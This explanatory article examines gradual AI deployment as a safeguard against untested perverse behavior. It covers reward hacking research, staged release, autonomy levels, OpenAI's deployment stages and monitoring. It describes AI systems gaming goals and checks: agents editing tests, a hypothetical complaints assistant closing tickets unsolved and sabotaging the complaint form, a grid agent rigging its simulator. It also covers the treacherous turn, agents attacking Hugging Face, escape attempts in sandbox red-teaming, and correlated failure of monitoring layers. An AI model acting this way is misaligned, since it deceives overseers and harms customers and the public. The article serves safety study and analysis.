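# Gradual deployment of AI as a safeguard against untested perverse behavior

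## The worry about untested behavior and the proposed safeguard

Gradual deployment means giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system real-world power in small steps, with people watching what happens at each step before they allow the next. Deployment means putting a model to practical use, inside or outside the company that built it. Several AI developers, most prominently OpenAI, present gradual deployment as a safeguard. They reason that a system may have tendencies nobody saw in training, and that small steps will reveal them while the harm is still minor and people can still correct it.

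Perverse behavior satisfies the goal people gave a system, or the score its training rewarded, in a way its designers would reject. A familiar, minor example is a coding program that edits the tests it is supposed to pass. Developers look for such behavior in pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities or behavior before anyone puts it to use. But these evaluations cover only the situations developers thought to set up, and a model in use will encounter others.

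### How a flawed goal can look sound

Training requires a score, and designers can seldom write one that covers everything they care about. They use a proxy, such as ratings from human annotators, labels from another AI model, or a program that checks the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem, defines the "proxy gap" as the true value of an output minus the score the proxy gives it. Early in training the gap does little damage, because higher-scoring outputs are mostly better. Further optimization pushes the model towards unusual outputs where the proxy is unreliable. The score can then keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

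*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model of a content recommendation system to explain why a goal that leaves something out can help at first and harm later. The system's designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the model caps the sum of the squares of these quantities at 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, since diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

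Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below zero. The total is 16. The system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two quantities in its goal. When all four quantities reach 5, the total is 20, so both the proxy and the site have improved. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

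Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. Maximizing an incomplete goal eventually takes total value below any given level, however low, no matter which things the designers chose to include. This holds provided that trade-offs between the things people care about get bad enough when pushed far enough, and that some omitted thing can fall far enough.

In that model the options stay fixed and the system only moves further along them. New options can have the same effect more abruptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), described the mechanism on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles that he helped found. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes the tendency of the best-scoring solution to lie at an extreme of the range of possible solutions, where it may hardly count as an instance of what the designer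 had in mind. One early proposal was to train an AI to make people smile. While the system is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it can rearrange matter, it can produce the most smiling faces by making each one as small as possible, so the best-scoring solution is an enormous number of molecular smiley faces and no happy people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has observed that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to set all the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. On this view, the search systematically favors extremes, so the strange result is more than bad luck with an ambiguous instruction.

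Asking the system to settle for "enough" helps less than one might expect. Suppose the task is to fill a cauldron, and the system scores 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for anything less. A system that maximizes its chance of scoring 1 can still raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one of them breaks, so the workshop still floods.

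If programmers forbid a bad solution after seeing it, the system may move to the most similar solution that the ban does not cover, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes. In Yudkowsky's story, a system with the goal of human happiness does useful chores until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize heroin, so the system plans to give people cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official schedule, so it plans to use a new drug that is not listed. Later it plans to have a separate machine administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do so, then to run an advertising campaign. After the programmers block these plans too, the system goes back to its chores and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to find an option they can no longer veto.

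Yudkowsky expects this problem only when the system is searching for whatever serves some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbors of the forbidden solution, and nobody has stated exactly what is valuable in that domain. A ban on the center square in tic-tac-toe works because one can check all the other squares. Businesses that respond to a new law with a practice just outside its wording are closer to the case he has in mind.

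Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on the page that the problem would arise in this form. He thought a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions was so plainly doomed that reasonable people would build something else. Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives would probably turn out to include a maximizing step too, once somebody worked out the details. They did not resolve the disagreement, and how widely the argument applies depends on who was right.

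### A complaints assistant

A hypothetical office example shows the same mechanism as the molecular smiley faces. A company gives an AI assistant the goal of reducing the number of open customer complaints.

At first the assistant can only draft replies, which a staff member reads and sends. The count falls when customers are satisfied, so writing a good reply is nearly the only way to lower it. A bad solution is still possible, because a draft can promise a refund that the company does not offer. The staff member notices the promise before any customer sees it, deletes it and tells the developers.

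The company is pleased with the results and lets the assistant close tickets. The assistant can now lower the count of open tickets most quickly by closing them without solving the problems. Within days, customers notice and write back, and the support team sees many reopened tickets. The developers add a rule that no ticket may close until the customer has answered. The nearest solution the rule doesn't block is to send a vague question and count any reply, even "I am still waiting," as the required answer. Customers notice this too, but fewer of them complain again, so the support team gets a weaker signal.

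Next the assistant gets permission to change the complaint form, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as collecting order numbers. It adds required fields for a scanned receipt, a photograph, and a serial number from packaging that most buyers threw away. Fewer people finish the form, so the number of open complaints drops faster than honest support work could reduce it. At the extreme, nobody can complete the form and the number reaches zero, which is an example of edge instantiation. The customers who gave up know what happened, but they would have used the form to tell the company. The support team has a quiet week, and the managers see their best figures in years. They may learn the truth months later, from falling sales or a letter from a consumer regulator.

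The assistant's goal never changed. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this pattern using U for the criterion that the system maximizes and V for what people value, with V set to 0 for not running the system. The option with the highest U has a V above 0 among the narrow set of options available early on, but below 0 among the wider set available later. Watching the system early on is like drawing balls from a barrel, which supports statistical predictions about that barrel, but a second barrel may not resemble it. The page also describes a worse case, the "treacherous turn," in which a system models its programmers well enough to behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it. The complaints assistant can go wrong without such deception, because nobody at the company had thought of the form. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes this kind of failure, in which people judge a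 goal by the options that occur to them.

Researchers have produced a similar reversal in simulation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately chosen proxies in four settings (road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then measured their performance by the true standard. In five of the nine cases, the true result got worse as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. One traffic agent was meant to shorten commutes but was scored on average speed. Smaller models let a car merge from an on-ramp by slowing the others a little. Larger models stopped the car from merging at all, which raised the average because the many drivers already on the highway kept their speed. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends would miss some failures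 of this sort. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates the general pattern, in which true reward rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

A flawed goal does not always do damage, though. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger models typically flew better and earned more real points. The experiments were also simulations with proxies chosen for study, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often a commercial product will go wrong.

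Reward hacking outside the laboratory has not been catastrophic so far either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, grant that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically patch a goal once they identify the failure. They worry about failures nobody has identified yet. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well when outages are few and the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid looks better than before by both measures, but a catastrophic blackout has become much more likely.

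Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the information a designer would have to supply in advance to make a very capable agent safe. In bits, the limit is (1/p) × D, where D grows with the difficulty of singling out a safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, taken for the most achievable one. When p is tiny, naming one safe outcome does little because the world may not permit it, so the agent needs a long list of fallbacks. For the coding agent, they suggest the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. In its main form, the proof makes the strong assumptions that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other and that the goal stays fixed from the start. They also acknowledge that companies often deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly maximize such a goal while in use.

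Their analysis is more hopeful about less capable agents. An agent that does nothing, or acts at random, leaves the grid about as safe as it was, since causing a catastrophe takes competence. They also show that an agent with a crude goal can do better than no agent at all if its capability is suitably limited. They leave to future work whether people could then safely raise that capability by updating the goal as they go, which is more or less the question that gradual deployment raises.

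### The safeguard and its five conditions

People have argued for some time that observation will show whether an AI system is safe. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Arbital quotes, formulated a "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe, which holds that people can test a system rigorously in a constrained environment before they release it. *Context disaster* describes a similar argument that any moderately careful engineer will watch AI systems while they are weak and let only the well-behaved ones become strong.

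Gradual deployment adds repeated correction to this, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when repeated correction succeeds in their model. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and either keep the system's goal, replace it or switch the system off. If the system might destroy a great deal for a trivial gain, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, which yields no benefit. If it takes from things its goal leaves out only to benefit things its goal names, people can steer it towards steady improvement by naming whatever matters most to them at each interval. This works as long as the system does not change the world faster than people can react and does not hinder them when they change its goal. The people in the model have one large advantage over the managers of the complaints company, because they can see everything they care about, including what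 the goal leaves out.

For real systems, one can state the safeguard as an argument with five conditions. Gradual deployment protects against untested perverse behavior if all of them hold:

1. Power grows in small steps. Power includes the model's own abilities as well as what people allow it to touch, so a more capable model with the old permissions is also a step.
2. People observe each step well enough for failures to show. A reader of draft replies meets this condition easily. A support team that counts open tickets does not, once the assistant controls the form.
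3. Failures at that step are bearable and reversible. The company can reopen a ticket, but it may never win back a customer who left.
4. Developers correct the failures before they take the next step, and they correct the underlying tendency, since a ban on one expression of it invites the nearest neighbor.
5. Lessons from one step hold at the next. Months of honest replies would have to say something about what the assistant does with a form.

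Falling short on one condition can undo the benefit of the others. The critics' central objection is that the first failure monitoring reveals may be irreversible, in which case even excellent monitoring is of little use. Small steps and prompt repairs also help little if a failure makes the metrics look good. The dispute over gradual deployment is about whether these conditions hold, both for the systems companies are building now and for the more capable ones they intend to build.

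## How access, permissions and autonomy are widened in steps

The complaints company mostly widened the assistant's permissions. It could also have opened the assistant to more departments, or let it work for longer before anyone checked its work. AI developers can likewise control who may use a model, what the model may do, and how long it acts without a person approving its steps.

A developer can change one control without changing the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares two agents, programs in which an AI model takes actions such as clicking buttons or running code. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. The other has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy even though it can do far less.

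### Who may use a model

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. Models with more parameters are generally more capable. OpenAI released the four versions from smallest to largest over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. People still argue about what the staged release showed.

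Once OpenAI released a model size, anyone could download it, so OpenAI could not take it back if it saw problems, though it could still withhold the next size.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places GPT-2's staged release on a range of six methods, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen but kept it fully closed. Staged release is next, followed by hosted access, in which people use the model through a website or app, as with ChatGPT. With access through an application programming interface (API), customers connect their own software to the model, which still runs on computers the developer controls. A downloadable release provides the weights, the model's trained parameters, so people can run the model themselves. A fully open release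 adds everything else, including the training data, as the BigScience research community did with its language model BLOOM.

The developer also chooses whether to vet users, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works fairly well for a hosted model because the developer can revoke a user's access. It works poorly for a downloadable one, since an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague and the developer may never find out.

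A developer's ability to see and undo what happens with its model falls most sharply when the weights leave its computers. A company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the company loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model, for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers stripped safeguards from a closed model through the provider's customization service, but a provider can detect that and cut off the customer.

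In 2022, Stability AI gave people hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after hosted access began, so nothing the company might learn from hosted use after that could delay or change their release.

Openness has a safety benefit, because outsiders can examine a downloadable model much more thoroughly than one they can only send questions to. In terms of the five conditions for gradual deployment, releasing the weights improves observation, but the developer loses most of its ability to correct the problems people find. Toh and Jain accept this tradeoff for weak models, where the worst outcome is mild, but reject it for the most capable ones.

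Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers, especially large companies, increasingly closed or limited access to their language models. OpenAI and Google still limit access to their flagship models, and they now release them to some users before others. OpenAI began the rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a limited set of organizations. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company promised access "over the coming days" to paying ChatGPT users and API customers. OpenAI also made the model's behavior depend on the user. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and the company plans to loosen those limits through a program called Daybreak. Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026) that Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30.

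A few days is a short interval by the standards of 2019. Solaiman wrote that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A few days with selected customers is long enough to notice obvious faults but little else. Slower observation of a model like Astra has to happen either inside the company before the first customer gets it or after the wide release.

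### What the model may do

Coding agents show most clearly how permissions widen, because they work directly on a programmer's files and can run commands on the programmer's computer.

The most cautious arrangement is read-only use. The agent can open and search files and suggest changes, but the programmer makes the changes by hand. The programmer monitors the agent by reading what it writes and can stop it by ignoring its suggestions. Little can go wrong directly, although the agent could still leak confidential files if it can read them and has internet access.

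Next, the programmer lets the agent make changes, but the agent must show each proposed edit or command and wait for approval. If an approved edit turns out badly, the programmer can usually restore the old file, since software projects keep earlier versions. But approval is the programmer's last chance to stop an email or a payment.

With automatic approval, the agent acts without waiting for the programmer's permission. The programmer can watch the work, interrupt it, or read the record afterwards. Some actions will finish before anyone has reviewed them, so safety depends more on what the agent can access and whether the project has backups.

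In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic described this default in a February study of how people use the agent, which the blog The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, on August 14 the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier runs an automated check when the agent uses a tool. Users who had set a different default kept it. Anthropic left auto mode off for enterprise and API customers unless they chose it, to give administrators time to review the change.

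Auto mode moves much of the routine checking from a person to a classifier, and the two may catch different problems. For example, if a coding agent edits the tests it is supposed to pass, a programmer who has to approve the edit may see that it weakens them. A classifier that looks for dangerous commands might allow the edit, because programmers routinely change test files. But a programmer tired from approving 50 edits that afternoon might miss the problem too, and fatigue doesn't affect the classifier.

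### How long the model acts without approval

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation belong to the same tradition. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed.

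Feng and colleagues define each level by the role left to the user. They keep the model, its tools and the computer it works on the same at every level, and they always ask it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarizes reports as the user works | Directs the whole job |
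| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the work with the user | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's views on sources and direction | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Picks the datasets and the report format, and asks only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off | Approves or rejects what the agent brings up |
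| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report alone | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

The user has fewer remedies at each higher level of autonomy. At level 2 the user can correct a bad paragraph directly, but at level 5 the user can only shut everything down, which people may hesitate to do over something that just looks odd.

Level 4 complicates human oversight because the agent must judge which of its actions are important enough to bring to the user. Feng and colleagues also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to get riskier actions approved. In their example, an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "yes" may fail a test of earning money entirely alone, yet it poses much the same risk as an agent that passes.

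Under one proposal, an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and working environment, and it would lapse if any of these changed. For instance, if a developer gave the agent a tool for editing a database, the agent would face new situations in which it ought to ask permission, and nobody would have tested whether it does. So developers may have to re-examine an agent's autonomy after adding a permission, even if they don't intend to increase it.

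Other scales combine what an agent can do with how closely people supervise it. The scale Toh and Jain propose runs from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. A combined scale gives a quick idea of the danger, but Feng's is more useful for deciding which control to tighten because it separates the two.

### Users take many of the steps themselves

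Feng and colleagues describe autonomy as a design decision for developers. But once a product has a setting for automatic approval, its users largely decide how much autonomy it has. The February study of Claude Code gives some idea of how they decide.

The technology news site The Decoder reported that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% among people with around 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki, a secondary summary of the study. In the same summary, the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% among people with about ten sessions to roughly 9% among experienced users.

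Both increases would make sense if experienced users stop checking every action and instead step in when something looks wrong, which would be a reasonable way to supervise. But the interruption rate may also be higher because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can simply refuse. Even with a 9% interruption rate, the agent does most of its work without interruption.

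Some users also let the agent run for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post about the findings, reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of work, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

Anthropic noticed that the increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. It concluded that better models were not the only cause and that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang." As evidence, it cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

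METR's figure cannot be compared directly with 45 minutes of running time, because it measures how long a task takes a human, and an agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time. The figure also describes tasks that the model fails half the time. Finally, it measures whether the model can finish a task, while the concern with perverse behavior is whether the model would finish it in a way the user would accept.

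The link between experience and trust calls for caution too. Anthropic said that some people may have preferred more independence from the start and taken a while to change the settings. People who had bad experiences may also have given up well before their 750th session, leaving the satisfied ones in the data.

All these figures predate the August change. Since then, new users on the affected plans have started with the agent approving most of its own work, subject to the classifier. In the February data, many users reached that point, but only after using the tool for a while.

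Programmers turn off approvals without a safety review. A programmer knows the project well but has seen only a few sessions. Anthropic can study far more, and its later analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. But the company may not know which files mattered or what a particular customer would consider damage. The evidence needed to judge the step is therefore split between them, and the programmer often makes the decision despite having less experience of the model.

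### OpenAI's three stages

A company has more control over the steps it takes before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes these steps. It divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from other systems. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on restricting what the model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should not. OpenAI tightened controls at this stage after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July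 2026.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the account, says that staff can then give the model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At this point, OpenAI relies more on alignment, safeguards built into the surrounding systems and live monitoring. It watches particularly for attempts to bypass security restrictions or send sensitive data outside.

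Internal deployment widens access and permissions together. It is a bigger step than it sounds, because an AI company's code and infrastructure are among the most valuable things a misbehaving model could reach. The model may already have permissions that few customers would give it, even though it hasn't been released to them.

In external deployment, OpenAI gives the model to outside people and organizations, some of whom use it on their own computers through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI then has less control over the model's environment and relies more on alignment and system-level controls. However, internal and external controls may not differ much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's documentation for those two later models describes similar controls for internal and external use.

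Relying less on sandboxing and more on alignment makes practical sense, because a model that can reach nothing is of little use. But untested perverse behavior is a flaw in alignment that the tests have missed. A sandbox limits the damage from such a flaw even if nobody knows about it, while evidence of good alignment gives no protection against a flaw it failed to reveal. After the sandbox opens, the main protection against a missed flaw is monitoring, along with any remaining limits on access. OpenAI says it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal uses that involve tools.

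For long unsupervised runs, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session, because actions that each look harmless can together get around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and decides whether to let the model continue.

Between stages, reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November account says only that the advisory group "may" review the judgments made at each stage. The reviews can hold a model back, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but on this description everyone who decides belongs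 to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it.

OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model during research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that stops the output if the system itself goes down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that in August, OpenAI's monitoring aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If an alert took that long, most of the delay would come before the decision to intervene, and an agent can run many commands in half an hour.

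Stopping a model does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model from every customer and restore an earlier version, but if an agent has deleted a customer's files, the customer can recover them only from a backup.

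## The case for learning from gradual deployment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case for gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans, to bring a risk of drastic accidents. He doubted that anyone could plan for these in the abstract. He wrote that what looks right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He therefore wanted to deploy less powerful versions first and learn from them, to reduce the number of situations with only "one shot to get it right."

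The complaints company caught the false refund promises this way, while its assistant could only draft replies. If the company had given the assistant the tickets and the complaint form on the first day, it would have had to discover every fault at once, after they had harmed customers.

Altman also wanted to give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. He thought safety research needed strong models, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable ones. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. His examples were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers.

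In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in April 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had made infrequent major upgrades in the past. He suggested that it could instead deploy successive checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training, so that each release would be only slightly better than the last. If he is right, developers have some control over how much a system changes between releases.

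Critics replied that early deployment takes away the time it is supposed to provide. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though it added that the forecasters had probably overreacted. Altman thought an early start might slow later progress, because developers would have less spare computing power to put into a new system all at once. But he also expected progress to become quite fast in the final stages, once AI could speed up its own development. If so, developers will have the least time to learn from each step when the systems are most powerful.

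### OpenAI's argument from continuity

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the argument a more explicit foundation. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that case, developers could only practice for the leap, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now expected a continuous path, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

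1. AI systems become more useful by degrees, so the first AGI will be one point in a series.
2. Theory and laboratory experiments cannot predict every failure, so developers must also observe their systems in the real world.
3. What developers learn from the current system helps them make the next one safe.
4. Deployment supplies these lessons, so it "aids rather than opposes safety."

The move from the first step to the third needs more support than OpenAI gives it. A steady rise in usefulness does not guarantee a steady change in behavior. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, agents became gradually more capable, yet in four cases the true result dropped suddenly. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune he thought iterative deployment worked best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's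 successive systems would differ so little (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

The fourth step also doesn't compare wider release with internal use. Even if a developer can learn a lot from the current model, it might learn the same things more safely by letting a few hundred employees use it. The case for wider release depends on outsiders finding things that employees would miss. That is plausible, since customers bring tasks and habits that no company can fully imitate, but it is a separate claim from continuity.

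OpenAI warned against assuming that current training methods produce alignment by default, and it called insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive." It also expected that some future models might carry risks too great for their benefits to justify. It might then deploy a model only in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The company proposed using secure settings with restricted capabilities to look for evidence of dangerous behavior that nobody can yet observe in the real world.

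These reservations bring OpenAI closer to its critics than the slogan about deployment suggests. If lessons may not carry over to a new training method, one model's good record is weaker evidence about a successor trained differently. OpenAI would then have to treat that successor partly as an unknown, as it says it did with GPT-2.

OpenAI combines gradual deployment with safety training, testing, monitoring and information security, so that a serious incident requires every layer to fail. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the layers would fail independently. If four independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But if the skill that defeats one layer also defeats the others, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Mowshowitz expects something like this from very capable models, although he thinks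 the layers help against misuse and against strange but non-malicious behavior. The complaints assistant's behavior is strange but not malicious, so his doubt applies less to it than to a system that tries to evade control.

He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop." He also suspects that OpenAI's reasons are mainly commercial and happen to coincide with the safety case. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* also noted that the new outlook suits the company's business strategy. A commercial motive is a reason to ask what evidence would lead OpenAI to hold back a profitable model, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

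OpenAI's more recent statements put more weight on the limits of gradual deployment. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) held that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. In September 2026, the company admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Fortune, 2026). That month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on OpenAI's website that, on the current path, the next few years would probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude," and he called for "extreme caution." Progress can be continuous and still very fast, so Pachocki does not flatly contradict the 2025 argument. But large jumps weaken that argument's central inference, that the current system is a good guide to the next.

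### Finding failures, adapting society and improving safety practice

People who defend gradual deployment often say that it exposes failures no test anticipated, gives society time to adapt, and lets developers improve their safety practice through trial and error. Only the first benefit directly concerns perverse behavior. OpenAI sorts the dangers of AI into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption, and perverse behavior belongs under misaligned AI. A customer who finds that the complaints assistant closed her ticket without solving her problem has discovered a case of perverse behavior, and the developers can then look for the cause and fix it.

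Real use can also expose misuse, such as when a fraudster finds a purpose for a model that its developers had not considered. The company can cut off the fraudster without changing the model, but removing a customer does not fix a flaw in the model's goal.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. The paper traces harm from the development of a capability, through its spread and use, to an initial harm and then the wider impact. Adaptation intervenes at the last three stages. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognize the emails, and plant misleading documents among its files so that a successful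 thief gains less.

Staged release falls outside this definition of adaptation because it changes how a capability spreads. Bernardi and colleagues value it because developers can monitor how people use a system while access is still limited. This early information gives others more time to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked.

Preparation can sometimes begin before deployment, though. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Forecasts, records of large training runs and pre-deployment evaluations can prompt such work. A limited release adds evidence about how people use the system, and that evidence matters most when the forecasts are poor.

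Withholding a model seldom keeps its capabilities scarce for long, which is the stronger reason to use the time well. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A developer that releases its model slowly may therefore give society time to prepare before many less careful developers have something similar.

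The value of a head start depends on how quickly institutions can use it. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may become permanent if a harmful process goes unchecked even for a while. A sudden loss of jobs, for example, could cause instability that is harder to repair than problems in the early stages of automation would have been.

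Most of this concerns misuse and disruption. Two of the paper's three worked examples are election manipulation and terrorist cyberattacks. The third, in which institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI, comes closer to perverse behavior, and the suggested defenses include human review, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Such measures can limit the damage from a flawed goal even if no one finds the flaw. For example, if the complaints company also keeps a telephone line that the assistant cannot alter, customers who give up on the form can still reach a person, even if no one at the company had imagined that the assistant might tamper with the form.

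*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) argues that companies should release their safety policies early and revise them often, an argument easily mistaken for OpenAI's. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, was writing about if-then commitments, in which a company promises extra protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a company would have to add protections if it found that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

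Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators can estimate the probability of a specific event, damage to the reactor core. The risks of AI are broader and vaguer, and many concern systems that do not exist yet. Solid answers about these risks may not be available until dangerous systems exist, and mature risk management could take decades to develop. He therefore thinks that if companies don't make rough commitments, they will usually make none. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all described their early policies as provisional, and he suggested that critics judge such policies less by their rigor than by whether companies keep improving them. He acknowledged that the companies had published few updates by the end of 2024.

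He also saw that governments would find this harder than companies, because every change to a law means a new political fight. He suggested either laws that require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies, or new agencies that begin with limited powers.

A company could follow Karnofsky's advice without releasing a model to the public, by trying out a safety policy on internal use. This would help guard against perverse behavior indirectly, since practice can reveal that alerts reach the wrong person or that nobody has the authority to halt a model. The company would learn much less about whether it has set the threshold for a catastrophe in the right place, because nobody can observe repeated catastrophes and adjust.

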